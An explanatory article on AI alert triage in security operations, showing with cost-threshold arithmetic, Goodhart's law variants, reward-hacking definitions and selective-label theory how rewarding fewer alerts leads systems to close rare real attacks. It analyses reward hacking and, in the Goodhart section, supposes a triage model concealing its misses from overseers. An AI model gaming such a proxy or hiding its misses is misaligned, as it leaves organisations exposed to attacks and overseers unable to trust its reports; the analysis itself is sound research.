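# AI alert triage rewarded for reducing noise, and how it comes to bury rare safety signals

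## What alert triage does and what it is rewarded for

Alert triage means deciding which warnings a person sees, in what order, and which ones nobody reads. An alert is any signal meant to get a person's attention, such as a security warning, an alarm from a bedside monitor, a bank transfer flagged by a fraud rule, or a message in a work inbox. People used to do most of this sorting by hand. Organisations now give much of it to software, and lately to large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), because alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them. Problems start when organisations judge that software by how many alerts it removes, which is the easiest thing to count. A system that scores well on this measure can remove the rare alert that mattered.

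### One alert, from detector to analyst

In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois, through a badly configured database. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the attack from the centre's records. The attacker found the open database at 03:42, was downloading files to the server by 03:44, and then used the server to scan at least 250 computers outside the centre. The scan matched a rule in the centre's network monitoring system, which raised an alert.

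That monitoring system is the detector. It turns raw activity into alerts and sends them to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks, for triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first tier of triage as a choice between closing an alert, which ends it without further human review, and escalating it to a person who can investigate it properly. Wrongly closing an alert can do more harm than wrongly escalating it, because a needless escalation takes somebody a few minutes, while an attack behind a closed alert may continue. In Illinois, the analysts did respond. They blocked the server and confirmed that the download was malicious.

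An automated triage stage sits between the detector and the analyst. Canale (2026) built one for a simulated company network, described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. It gives a language model the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context about the people and machines involved. The model returns a verdict, a confidence and a list of the events it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" and the confidence is 0.7 or more, the alert closes without an analyst seeing it. If Illinois had used such a stage, and the model had judged the scan to be routine maintenance with at least that confidence, no analyst would have seen that alert.

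Triage can pass on a false alarm, which is an alert with no real problem behind it. It can also produce a missed alarm by closing an alert that has a real problem behind it or ranking it so low that nobody gets to it. Recall measures how well triage avoids missed alarms. It is the share of alerts with a real problem behind them that triage escalates. If 10 alerts are real and triage escalates 6, recall is 0.6.

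A single attack can set off many alerts, so it matters whether a study counts alerts or attacks. The Illinois intruder set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them from one burst of login attempts. Closing all 1,069 would have hidden nothing as long as an analyst read one of the others. Canale therefore counts recall per attack, and distinguishes an attack alert that the model closed from an attack left with no alert at all.

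### Why most alerts are false

The base rate is the share of alerts of a given kind that are real. It is usually tiny, and a good detector does surprisingly little to raise it. Suppose 100,000 events pass through a network and 10 of them are real attacks. The detector catches all 10, and it wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. But 1% of 99,990 is about 1,000, so the real share of its alerts is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx \frac{10}{1{,}010} \approx 1\%.$$

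Harmless events outnumber attacks ten thousand to one, so a small error rate on harmless events produces far more false alerts than real ones. Even when the detector misses no attacks, only about one alert in a hundred is real.

Axelsson showed how hard it is to engineer away false alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those records would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

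The share of alerts that point to real attacks can be much lower in working security centres than in the textbook calculation. Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from the Illinois centre, covering four years at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. That is a share of the alerts the detector had already raised, so it is a hundred times smaller than the one in a hundred above.

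The share of alerts that are real depends on what counts as "real". At least 27% of the Illinois alerts recorded failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that an organisation knowingly keeps for its old systems. The 21 practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic also attributed most false alarms to benign triggers. These are false alarms in the sense used above, but they don't look false, so someone has to know the local context to dismiss them. Failed attacks are harder to classify. If a team counts them as real, its base rate is above a quarter, compared with about one in ten thousand if it counts only break-ins. A triage system that closes every failed attack is therefore missing large numbers of real alerts under the first definition, but doing its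 job under the second.

### The case for fewer alerts

The case for reducing noise starts with analysts' limited attention. According to Canale, attention limits a large security team more than computing power does, so he judges every design by the share of attacks it finds within ten false alarms a day. On this view, attacks found beyond that limit hardly count because nobody will get to them. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) links alert fatigue to staff leaving and to a higher chance of missing genuine incidents. Axelsson expected that if most alarms were false, the person on duty would learn to ignore them all, even when there were few enough to check one by one. The standard cautionary example is the retailer Target, whose security team did not heed alerts from its tools before a large data breach.

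Supporters also point out that analysts triaging by hand bury alerts too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 works, lists the habits that overloaded analysts fall into: suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules, skimming by severity, and trusting whatever score the tool assigns. *From Triage to Threat Hunts* (The Hacker News, 2026), a promotional piece with a fair point, argues that teams already skip low-severity alerts to save time, whereas software can investigate every one. An automated system should therefore be compared with a tired analyst using rules of thumb, because no analyst can read every alert carefully at these volumes.

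The evidence that a flood of false alarms makes people miss real ones is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups, 51 people in all, who each judged about 50 simulated alarms. Half the alarms were false in the first group and 86% in the second. The second group took about 40% longer, and a much smaller share of its escalations were correct (a median of 33%, against 80%). But the median share of real alarms caught was 83% in the first group and 86% in the second, which was not a significant difference. This result doesn't settle much, because most real work sessions last longer than an hour, the second group had only seven real alarms to catch, and its mean detection rate was lower (69%, against 78%). Earlier work on phishing emails found that detection dropped when 99% of the alarms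 were false, a rate closer to that in practice.

Limited staff capacity is a better argument for filtering alerts than fatigue, and it holds whether or not fatigue is a problem. The Illinois centre had nine staff and received 24,000 alerts on its quietest days, or about 2,700 per person. At 21 seconds per alert, the pace of the slower group in the experiment, each person would need about sixteen hours to read their share. Since 2020 a router there has automatically blocked some sources, which helps, but the staff still need some filter on the alerts that reach them.

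### Four measures of success

An organisation that installs a filter wants to know whether it works, and four measures come up again and again.

Closure time is the interval between an alert's arrival and its closing. Rapid7's *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022) names mean time to close and the number of issues closed as the most common metrics in security centres. A team can close alerts quickly because it is competent or because it has stopped investigating them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that measuring how quickly tickets are closed may push staff to dismiss alerts as false positives when they should investigate.

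Analyst workload is the number of alerts that reach people, or the hours people spend on them. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports results from customer trials by the security company Stellar Cyber. By the company's own figures, its software saved 19 minutes of every analyst hour and closed 8,047 alerts as confident false positives, 64% of all the verdicts it issued. Knight, in *Agentic AI, alert fatigue and risk*, objects that reducing the count mostly shifts the decision about which alerts matter to software, before an analyst gets involved. The count doesn't measure whether the software decided well.

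A related goal is a quiet inbox, with few alerts left on the screen. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) reports that an executive at the software company Elastic calls his version "Alert Zero", a state in which only validated, real threats reach analysts. This definition depends on validation, but a count of unread items is the same whether the software investigated the missing alerts or merely suppressed them.

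User satisfaction covers ratings, approvals and complaints from the people the system serves. In triage it can take the form of a reward learned from preferences. Ndichu and colleagues describe one system that trains on a model of what analysts prefer. The nearest everyday figure is how often the system agrees with analysts. Stellar Cyber says that its software and human analysts reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time. When real threats are rare, agreement can be high even if a system misses every attack. If one alert in a hundred is real, a system that closes everything agrees with a flawless analyst 99% of the time. Stellar Cyber's software didn't close everything, since it escalated 1,875 alerts as real threats, but the agreement figure doesn't show whether the remaining 0.3% were needless escalations or missed attacks.

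Suppose triage closes two alerts in twenty seconds each, one from a nightly backup and one from the hijacked server in Illinois. Both closures have the same effect on closure time, workload and inbox size, and neither draws a complaint, because people can't complain about alerts they never saw. The harm from the second appears later and elsewhere, and may never be traced back to the closed alert. Investigations after successful attacks at the Illinois centre took 53 days on average, so a monthly report on closure times would have gone out long before a typical investigation ended.

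### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All four measures are proxy objectives, which are measurable quantities that people tune a system to improve in place of the outcome they want. The outcome here is roughly to stop the attacks that matter at an acceptable cost, and no dashboard shows that directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. Closure time may be a decent sign that a team is working well when nobody is trying to reduce it. Once people or software optimize for it, they find ways to close alerts quickly that have nothing to do with how well the team is working.

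The 1,010 alerts from the earlier count show how this happens without anyone intending it. Suppose a manager can run the triage software in two settings. The cautious setting escalates 200 alerts, including all 10 real ones. The brisk setting escalates 60, including 6 of the real ones. The brisk setting scores better on workload and the quiet inbox, and very likely on closure time. It may also score better on satisfaction, since one in ten of its escalations is real, against one in twenty for the cautious setting, so it feels more accurate to the analysts. Its recall is only 0.6, against 1.0 for the cautious setting, but nobody would know that without checking the closed alerts.

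The manager in this example is conscientious and the software has no aims of its own. Picking the higher score is enough to cause the problem. It doesn't require "scheming", the term researchers who worry about AI use for a system that pursues hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. The same thing happens among people. A Rapid7 post describes, without accusing them of anything, analysts who were rewarded for speed and came to favour detections they could quickly dismiss over slower ones that contained more real attacks. *Mismatched SOCs*, Gwavava and Morin's case study of one university security centre, found that the analysts with the best performance figures were not necessarily the ones who did most for the centre's goals.

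### Trained, configured or selected

A proxy objective can get into a triage system by several routes, and they call for different evidence.

Training on an objective changes the model itself. Many of the filters in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues learn from analysts' past decisions, so if those analysts closed alerts in a hurry, the filter learns to repeat their hasty decisions. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. One such design ranks alerts in the queue and is rewarded according to what analysts then do with them. A habit learned this way doesn't appear in any setting, so the owner can discover it only by testing.

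Configuration changes the rule for closing alerts without changing the model. In Canale's example, the model may close an alert at a confidence of 0.7. Under a stricter policy it needs 0.9, and the alert's risk score must also be below 0.9. Simple arithmetic gives the closing threshold that a reward for fewer alerts implies. Engineers can see such a setting and reverse it in a minute, but it can still do damage. Ndichu and colleagues formally define the filtering task as minimising the share of real alerts missed while suppressing at least a target share of all alerts. If that target is 99.5%, the filter must close 1,005 of the 1,010 alerts above. Only 1,000 of the 1,010 are false, so even a perfect filter has to close five real ones.

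Selection happens when a buyer or developer compares finished systems and keeps the one with the better figures. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a small example of such a comparison, between fixed rules and a language model that answers "escalate" or "close". The language model had higher recall and cut the simulated mean time to triage from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes. The test had six alerts, far too few to measure performance on rare ones, but it did score recall as well as speed. A buyer who sees only the minutes saved will favour whichever product closes the most alerts, even if no developer trained a model to close them.

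These routes matter for reading the evidence because we can't tell from a missed alarm alone what caused it. The language-model approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compare differ in how they organise an investigation, but none involves a reward for closing alerts. When such a system dismisses an attack, poor evidence-gathering may fully explain the mistake. Attributing it to the objective requires either a comparison that changes only the objective or a record of people adjusting a system to reduce alert numbers.

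## How a reward for fewer alerts comes to close the rare real ones

A short calculation can isolate the effect of an objective by keeping the model and the alerts the same and changing only what counts towards the score. It compares the loss from closing an alert, as the alert's owner would count it, with the loss that shows up in the figures.

### The closing threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real. Escalating it takes $c$ minutes of an analyst's time. Closing it costs nothing if it is false. If it is real, the organisation suffers a loss $M$, which we can also express in minutes of work. The expected cost of closing is then $pM$, and an owner who wants the lowest total cost should close the alert only when $pM$ is less than $c$, which means

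$$p < \frac{c}{M}.$$

The right-hand side is the closing threshold, the probability of a real problem below which closing beats escalating.

Escalation costs $c$ even when the alert is real, since the analyst spends the time either way. People often get this kind of entry in a cost table wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points to a published table for loan decisions that lists a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one. The two entries should be equal, because the bank lends no money in either case and its cash flow is the same.

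The score differs from the owner's interest in two ways. A missed alarm counts against the system only if somebody discovers it, which happens with probability $d$. And where user satisfaction counts, each escalation may also cost some displeasure $u$, again converted into minutes. A system that minimises this scored cost closes an alert when $pdM$ is less than $c+u$, so its threshold is

$$p < \frac{c+u}{dM}.$$

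The scored threshold is $(1+u/c)/d$ times the owner's. The loss $M$ cancels out of this ratio because a more damaging attack lowers both thresholds in the same proportion. The ratio is therefore the same for a catastrophe as for a nuisance.

A model can end up near the scored threshold even if nobody writes this formula down. Training that rewards a model for scoring well pushes it towards that threshold, and a team that keeps adjusting a confidence setting until its monthly figures stop improving will also end up near it.

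### Five real alerts among 500

Suppose an escalation takes 10 minutes and a missed alarm does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes of work, roughly a month for one person. Suppose also that the organisation discovers 2% of its missed alarms and that displeasure doesn't affect the score. The owner would want an alert escalated when the probability that it is real exceeds $10/10{,}000 = 0.001$. The score counts only discovered misses, so it rewards escalation only when that probability exceeds $10/(0.02 \times 10{,}000) = 0.05$, a threshold fifty times higher.

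Now 500 alerts arrive that look alike, perhaps logins at odd hours from maintenance accounts, and 5 of them are real. The model can't tell which 5, so it correctly gives each alert a 0.01 probability of being real. That is above the owner's threshold but below the one implied by the score. The owner would want a person to see all 500, but the model gets a better score by closing them all.

| Cost in minutes | Escalate all 500 | Close all 500 |
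|---|---|---|
| Analyst time | 5,000 | 0 |
| Losses from missed alarms | 0 | 50,000 |
| Part of those losses that somebody discovers, on average | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total for the owner | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Total in the score | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Closing the alerts looks like a gain of 4,000 minutes and is in fact a loss of 45,000.

Even the visible 1,000 minutes will rarely appear in any one report, because it is an average over many batches. With five misses and a 2% chance of discovering each, about nine batches in ten pass with no discovery, and their reports show a saving of 5,000 minutes with no loss. In about one batch in ten, somebody traces a loss of 10,000 minutes to a closed alert. A manager who checks the filter after every batch will usually find nothing wrong, and could easily blame the exception on bad luck.

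Closing the 500 alerts does save 83 hours, and a busy team may have better uses for them. If an analyst could spend the next ten minutes on an alert with a 5% chance of being real, spending them on one with a 1% chance gives up 500 minutes of expected protection to gain 100. When there are enough of the likelier alerts to fill the shift, the owner's threshold is 0.05, and closing the 500 is the right decision. So $c$ should include the value of whatever the analyst would otherwise have been doing. But the score produces the high threshold by leaving out 98% of the losses, and it does so whether or not the team is short of time.

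### Rare, ambiguous and unwelcome alerts

Changing the inputs one at a time shows why some kinds of alert suffer more than others. A missed alarm costs 10,000 minutes throughout.

| Case | $c$ | $u$ | $d$ | Owner's threshold | Scored threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous alert | 60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| Unwelcome alert | 10 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
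| Misses half as easy to discover | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Rarity lowers $p$ but doesn't change either threshold. An alert of a kind that is real one time in ten stays above the upper threshold of 0.05, while one that is real one time in a hundred, like those from the detector described earlier, falls into the gap. If only one in 5,000 is real, $p$ is below the gap and the owner would close the alert too, so rarity does harm only when the possible loss is large enough to justify looking. The Illinois centre's figure of one alert in 10,000 falls in the gap only if a missed attack causes a loss equivalent to more than 100,000 minutes of work, close to a year for one person, which is plausible for a serious breach.

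Ambiguity raises $c$, because the analyst may have to spend an hour reconstructing events or phoning the owner of a machine. Closing somewhat more alerts is reasonable here, since the owner's threshold also rises, to 0.006. But the scored threshold rises to 0.3, so a system would close an alert that had a one-in-four chance of being an attack. Ambiguous alerts are also more likely to have middling probabilities, because they lack the evidence that would move $p$ towards 0 or 1.

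Unwelcome news raises $u$, such as when an executive learns from an alert that his own account looks compromised, or when an alert holds up a software release that a team has promised for Friday. Displeasure equivalent to 20 minutes triples the scored threshold to 0.15 and leaves the owner's at 0.001. $c$ should include annoyance that has a real cost, such as when needless warnings lead people to ignore the next one, but not dislike of hearing about a real problem.

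These effects add up, so an alert that takes an hour to check and also annoys its recipient has a scored threshold of 0.4. A reward that Canale used to train a triage model happens to imply the same threshold.

### When nobody discovers the misses

As $d$ shrinks, the scored threshold keeps rising, and in the starting case it passes 1 once the organisation discovers fewer than one missed alarm in a thousand. Closing then scores better than escalating for every alert, even one that is certainly an attack. At $d=0$, closing carries no penalty whether or not the alert is real, while escalating always carries a ten-minute penalty. Elkan gives the general rule that if one choice carries no more penalty than another in every possible case, it is optimal never to make the other. Improving the model doesn't help, because $p$ no longer affects the decision.

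Closure time and workload counts imply $d=0$, because neither includes a term for missed alarms. Some more careful measures also leave missed alarms out. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three triage methods on 74,909 alerts from working security operations, each with an analyst's verdict. It ranked the methods mainly by the share of escalated alerts that turned out to be false. At the main setting, a policy trained by reinforcement learning escalated no false alerts, and this held until it had escalated about 11,000 alerts. But 37,205 of the alerts were real, so even at that point it had escalated at most 30% of the real ones.

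Over the whole test set, the same policy separated real alerts from false ones about as well as a coin toss. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.488. Ghifiardi and Rachman reply that AUC is the wrong measure because they trained the policy on a different reward. The perfect figure also depends on their counting groups of similar alerts. Counted individually, about half of the policy's top-ranked alerts were false, a discrepancy they attribute to ties between identical scores. Their comparison did fix how many groups each method had to escalate, so no method could win by closing everything. Without a quota like that, a system could escalate one obvious attack, close everything else, and still have a perfect share of real alerts among those it escalated.

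### Which types of Goodhart's law fit

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four types of failure that the law covers: causal, extremal, regressional and adversarial.

Causal Goodhart fits alert counts best. It occurs when people act on a measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. A network with fewer problems usually produces fewer alerts, so a short queue is normally a good sign. But closing alerts shortens the queue without removing any problems. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher altering pupils' grades. Unlike altering a grade, which teaches pupils nothing, closing a false alarm has some benefit because it saves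 ten minutes.

The problem also fits extremal Goodhart, in which a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops doing so when pushed far enough. If a team raises its closing threshold from zero in small steps, each step up to 0.001 closes alerts that the owner would also have closed, so the score improves and the owner benefits. Between 0.001 and 0.05, the score keeps improving while the owner's total cost rises. A pilot project that closed only alerts from nightly backups would correctly find that closing them was safe, but that result wouldn't show whether the next thousand closures would be safe.

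Regressional Goodhart affects any triage model to some degree, but it can't explain the example of 500 alerts. It arises because picking the best scores on a noisy measure also picks out favourable noise. In triage, the alerts with the lowest estimated probabilities include some that the model has underestimated by chance. In the example, though, the model's estimate is exactly right, and the error is in the penalty for a missed alarm, which is always too low.

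The distribution of the error affects how much harm results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak. An error has a heavy tail when enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If that tail is also thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores, and pushing the measure higher does harm. The triage score looks more like this second case. When the system closes the 500 alerts, the score is right about 495 of them and understates the loss on the other five by an average of 9,800 minutes each. The mathematical result doesn't carry over directly, because losses in the example have an upper limit.

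Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, such as an intruder who learns which alerts get closed and makes an attack resemble them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. An analyst who earns a bonus for each closed ticket fits that description well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early experimental study of optimising against a learned reward, reserves the adversarial label for models that actively manipulate the measure, and describes its own models as too weak to do so. A triage model that concealed its misses, and so lowered $d$, would be an example.

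According to *Embedded Agency*, the types of Goodhart failure tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. Alert triage doesn't follow this order very closely, because an engineer can take just a minute to write a rule that suppresses a whole class of alerts, and that weak optimisation is enough to produce both causal and extremal failures.

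### A hackable proxy

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this is possible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

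$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

With losses counted as negative rewards, closing all 500 alerts ($\pi$) has a value of −50,000 for the owner's interest ($J_1$) and −1,000 for the score ($J_2$). Escalating them all ($\pi'$) has a value of −5,000 for both. The score is therefore a hackable proxy, because switching from escalating to closing raises it while leaving the owner worse off.

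Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one, but a reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. The triage score omits, on average, 9,800 minutes for every missed alarm and includes the ten minutes for an escalation, so it fails this test by a wide margin.

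However, the definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose at random between actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one ranks all policies equal. With a realistic mix of alerts, almost any underweighting of missed alarms therefore produces a hackable proxy. If the organisation discovered 90% of its misses, the scored threshold would be 0.0011 instead of 0.001, and each alert wrongly closed in that gap would lose the owner about a minute. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest counting only disagreements above a certain size. The 45,000 minutes in the example would exceed any sensible cut-off.

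Restricting the available policies can also remove the disagreement. Skalse and colleagues show that a finite set of policies always allows some useful proxy that isn't hackable. Suppose a product offers only three closing thresholds, all at or below 0.001, and displeasure doesn't count. If the model's probabilities are right, the highest threshold is then best both by the score and for the owner.

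*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to the everyday meaning. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which is whatever people were doing before. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. Suppose the team used to read a random half of the 500 alerts, and the owner's total loss was 27,500 minutes. If we count each missed alarm as its average visible loss of 200 minutes, the correlation between the score and the owner's interest across those alerts is about 0.94. An evaluator could reasonably take that as evidence that the proxy is excellent, yet the policy with the best score closes every alert and raises the owner's loss to 50,000 minutes. If the team had already been closing all 500 under a blanket rule, the same system would miss the same five attacks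 without counting as reward hacking, because the owner's loss would not have increased.

### Would a well-calibrated model solve the problem?

Someone who builds such models might object that the failure described above is merely a badly chosen setting. They would say the organisation should get a calibrated model, whose probabilities match reality (one in a hundred of the alerts it rates at 1% is real), and work out the right threshold from the costs. Elkan recommends essentially this for decisions with unequal costs.

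The recipe can greatly reduce missed attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied it to a public set of network traffic, with simulated analysts and a penalty for missed attacks ten times that for false alarms. That ratio gives a threshold of $1/11$, or about 0.09, in place of the usual 0.5. (Their formula assigns no penalty to escalating a real alert. If it assigned the same penalty as for a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1.) With one of their two models, calibration and the new threshold together cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert rated between 0.45 and 0.55, but it can't have contributed because those alerts were already above the threshold.

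The objection is therefore right when the score penalises missed alarms properly and the organisation finds out about them. Chowdhury and Tanvir's study met both conditions by design. They set the penalties themselves, and every record in the data set is labelled, so $d$ was 1. Attacks were also common in their data, which makes the result weak evidence about rare ones.

Outside a benchmark, someone has to estimate $M$, the cost of a missed alarm. Elkan (2001), summarising work with Bianca Zadrozny in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, noted that costs, like probabilities, differ from case to case and are unknown in advance, so both need estimating. A missed alarm on a test machine may waste an afternoon, while one on a payroll database may do far more damage. Setting $M$ ten times too low makes the organisation's threshold ten times too high.

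Accounting for undiscovered misses is harder. In principle, the score can correct for a low discovery rate $d$ by setting the penalty for each discovered miss at $M/d$, which in the example is 500,000 minutes instead of 10,000. The average penalty is then correct, although nine batches in ten still show none. But the organisation needs to know $d$, which depends on how many misses nobody found. The rate also varies with the kind of attack. Victims of ransomware soon notice that they can't open their files, while a quiet theft of data may never be discovered. Using a single average $d$ would leave the threshold too high for quiet thefts.

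The probabilities must also be right for the rare kind of alert, and overall calibration doesn't ensure that. Suppose a model rates 100,000 alerts at 0.0005, and 50 of them are real. It is perfectly calibrated on those alerts as a whole, and it closes them all because they fall below the owner's threshold of 0.001. If the 500 odd-hours logins are among them, with their 5 real attacks, the correct threshold still closes alerts that are twenty times likelier to be real than their rating. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, given enough data, applying a threshold to a fitted probability is the best policy if the model can represent the true probabilities, and falls short if it can't. Learning methods can fail this condition when one class is rare. Elkan observes that a standard method for building decision trees then often prunes the tree until it predicts only the common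 class. More labelled examples of the odd-hours logins would expose the error, but once triage closes them unseen, no new labels arrive.

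## Why closed alerts do not correct the model

Analysts investigate only the alerts that triage escalates. They record whether each one was real, and the model can later train on their answers. If the ticketing system files a closed alert as benign, the next round of training counts it as another harmless example, and the model becomes slightly more confident about closing similar alerts. This feedback is one-sided because only escalated alerts are checked. In the workflow that Ndichu and colleagues map, analysts' feedback from any stage shapes later filtering, so gaps in that feedback affect it too.

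A closed alert can enter the training data with no label or with a false one. A false "benign" label is worse than a missing one because it trains the model to treat an attack as harmless. Results from Tsegai and colleagues suggest how false labels could build up. When one of their language-model agents searched the logs and found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attacks, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. After empty searches, it dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attacks. If a team filed all 1,148 alerts as benign and trained on them, 18% of those labels would be wrong. The share would be much lower in a working security centre, where attacks are rarer than in that test, but every error would still label an attack as benign.

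### Apple tasting

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied the problem in its simplest form. A learner sees a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. It is a mistake to taste a rotten apple or discard a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In triage, escalating an alert corresponds to tasting an apple, and a real attack corresponds to a good apple.

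Their main result shows how much the missing feedback costs. Take a learner that hears the truth about every apple and makes at most $M_+$ mistakes by tasting rotten ones and $M_-$ by discarding good ones. They showed how to convert it into a learner with one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ apples is at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

The square root comes from a trade-off between wasted tastings and discarded good apples. Suppose that, with probability $q$, the learner tastes an apple it would otherwise discard. This wastes up to $qT$ tastings, and the learner discards about $1/q$ good apples before it discovers each error. The total, $qT + M_-/q$, is smallest when $q = \sqrt{M_-/T}$. Over 10,000 apples, the learner can therefore waste 100 tastings and discard 100 good apples because of an error that full feedback would correct after one mistake.

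One-sided feedback is especially bad for finding rare things, as an example in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose there are unlimited kinds of alert and only one kind is real. With full feedback, a learner can close every alert until it misses a real one. It then knows which kind to escalate, so it makes only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it doesn't find out that it closed a real alert, and even the best learner's expected mistakes grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of alerts. If instead every kind is real except one, a learner with one-sided feedback can escalate every alert until an investigation identifies the exception, so it makes only one mistake.

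Long and colleagues assumed that some rule separates good apples from rotten ones perfectly. The odd-hours logins break that assumption, because the model can't distinguish the 5 real ones from the other 495. Raman and colleagues showed that learning is still possible in such cases, in that the learner's average disadvantage against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero. But their measure counts both kinds of mistake equally. By that count, the best rule is to close all the logins, which makes 5 mistakes, whereas closing none makes 495. The guarantee therefore doesn't help an owner for whom a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm.

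Later work has relaxed other parts of the problem. The original method relied on random tasting, but Chase and Mehalel (2024) showed in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner can manage without randomness. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order of the apples, much as a triage system orders its queue, but the learner still learns nothing about an apple it rejects.

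### Selective labels

One-sided feedback also makes it hard to measure how well a model performs. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate this with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants aren't a random sample, so a model's performance on them may not reflect its performance on all defendants. Medical researchers noticed the same problem much earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks, traces it to 1983 work on "verification bias", the error that arises when only some patients receive the definitive test.

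With the brisk triage setting described earlier, a team that checks only escalated alerts will find 6 real ones, all of them escalated, and report a recall of 100% when the true recall is 60%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that relies on differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so their outcomes can be observed. Analysts working by hand differ in much the same way, but a filter that applies one threshold to every alert removes that variation.

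It also defeats the usual statistical correction, which gives more weight to labeled cases that were unlikely to get a label. A reviewed alert that had a one-in-twenty chance of review can count as twenty, but if a whole class of alerts has no chance of review, it has no labeled cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. *Hidden Tails* (2026) more cautiously calculates the full range of severe losses consistent with the observed outcomes. If nobody has learned whether any of the 500 logins was an attack, the labels alone are compatible with any number of attacks from 0 to 500.

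### Runaway feedback loops

Retraining can make the gap worse. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a simple model in which two districts share one patrol. An urn holds red balls for past incidents in one district and black balls for those in the other. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the patrol goes, and if the officers find a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually go almost entirely to the second. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, the busier of two districts ended up with all the patrols instead of the 57% it should have received.

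Alert triage can go wrong faster than this, because an alert closed as benign counts as a visit that found nothing, while a district without a patrol adds no balls to the urn.

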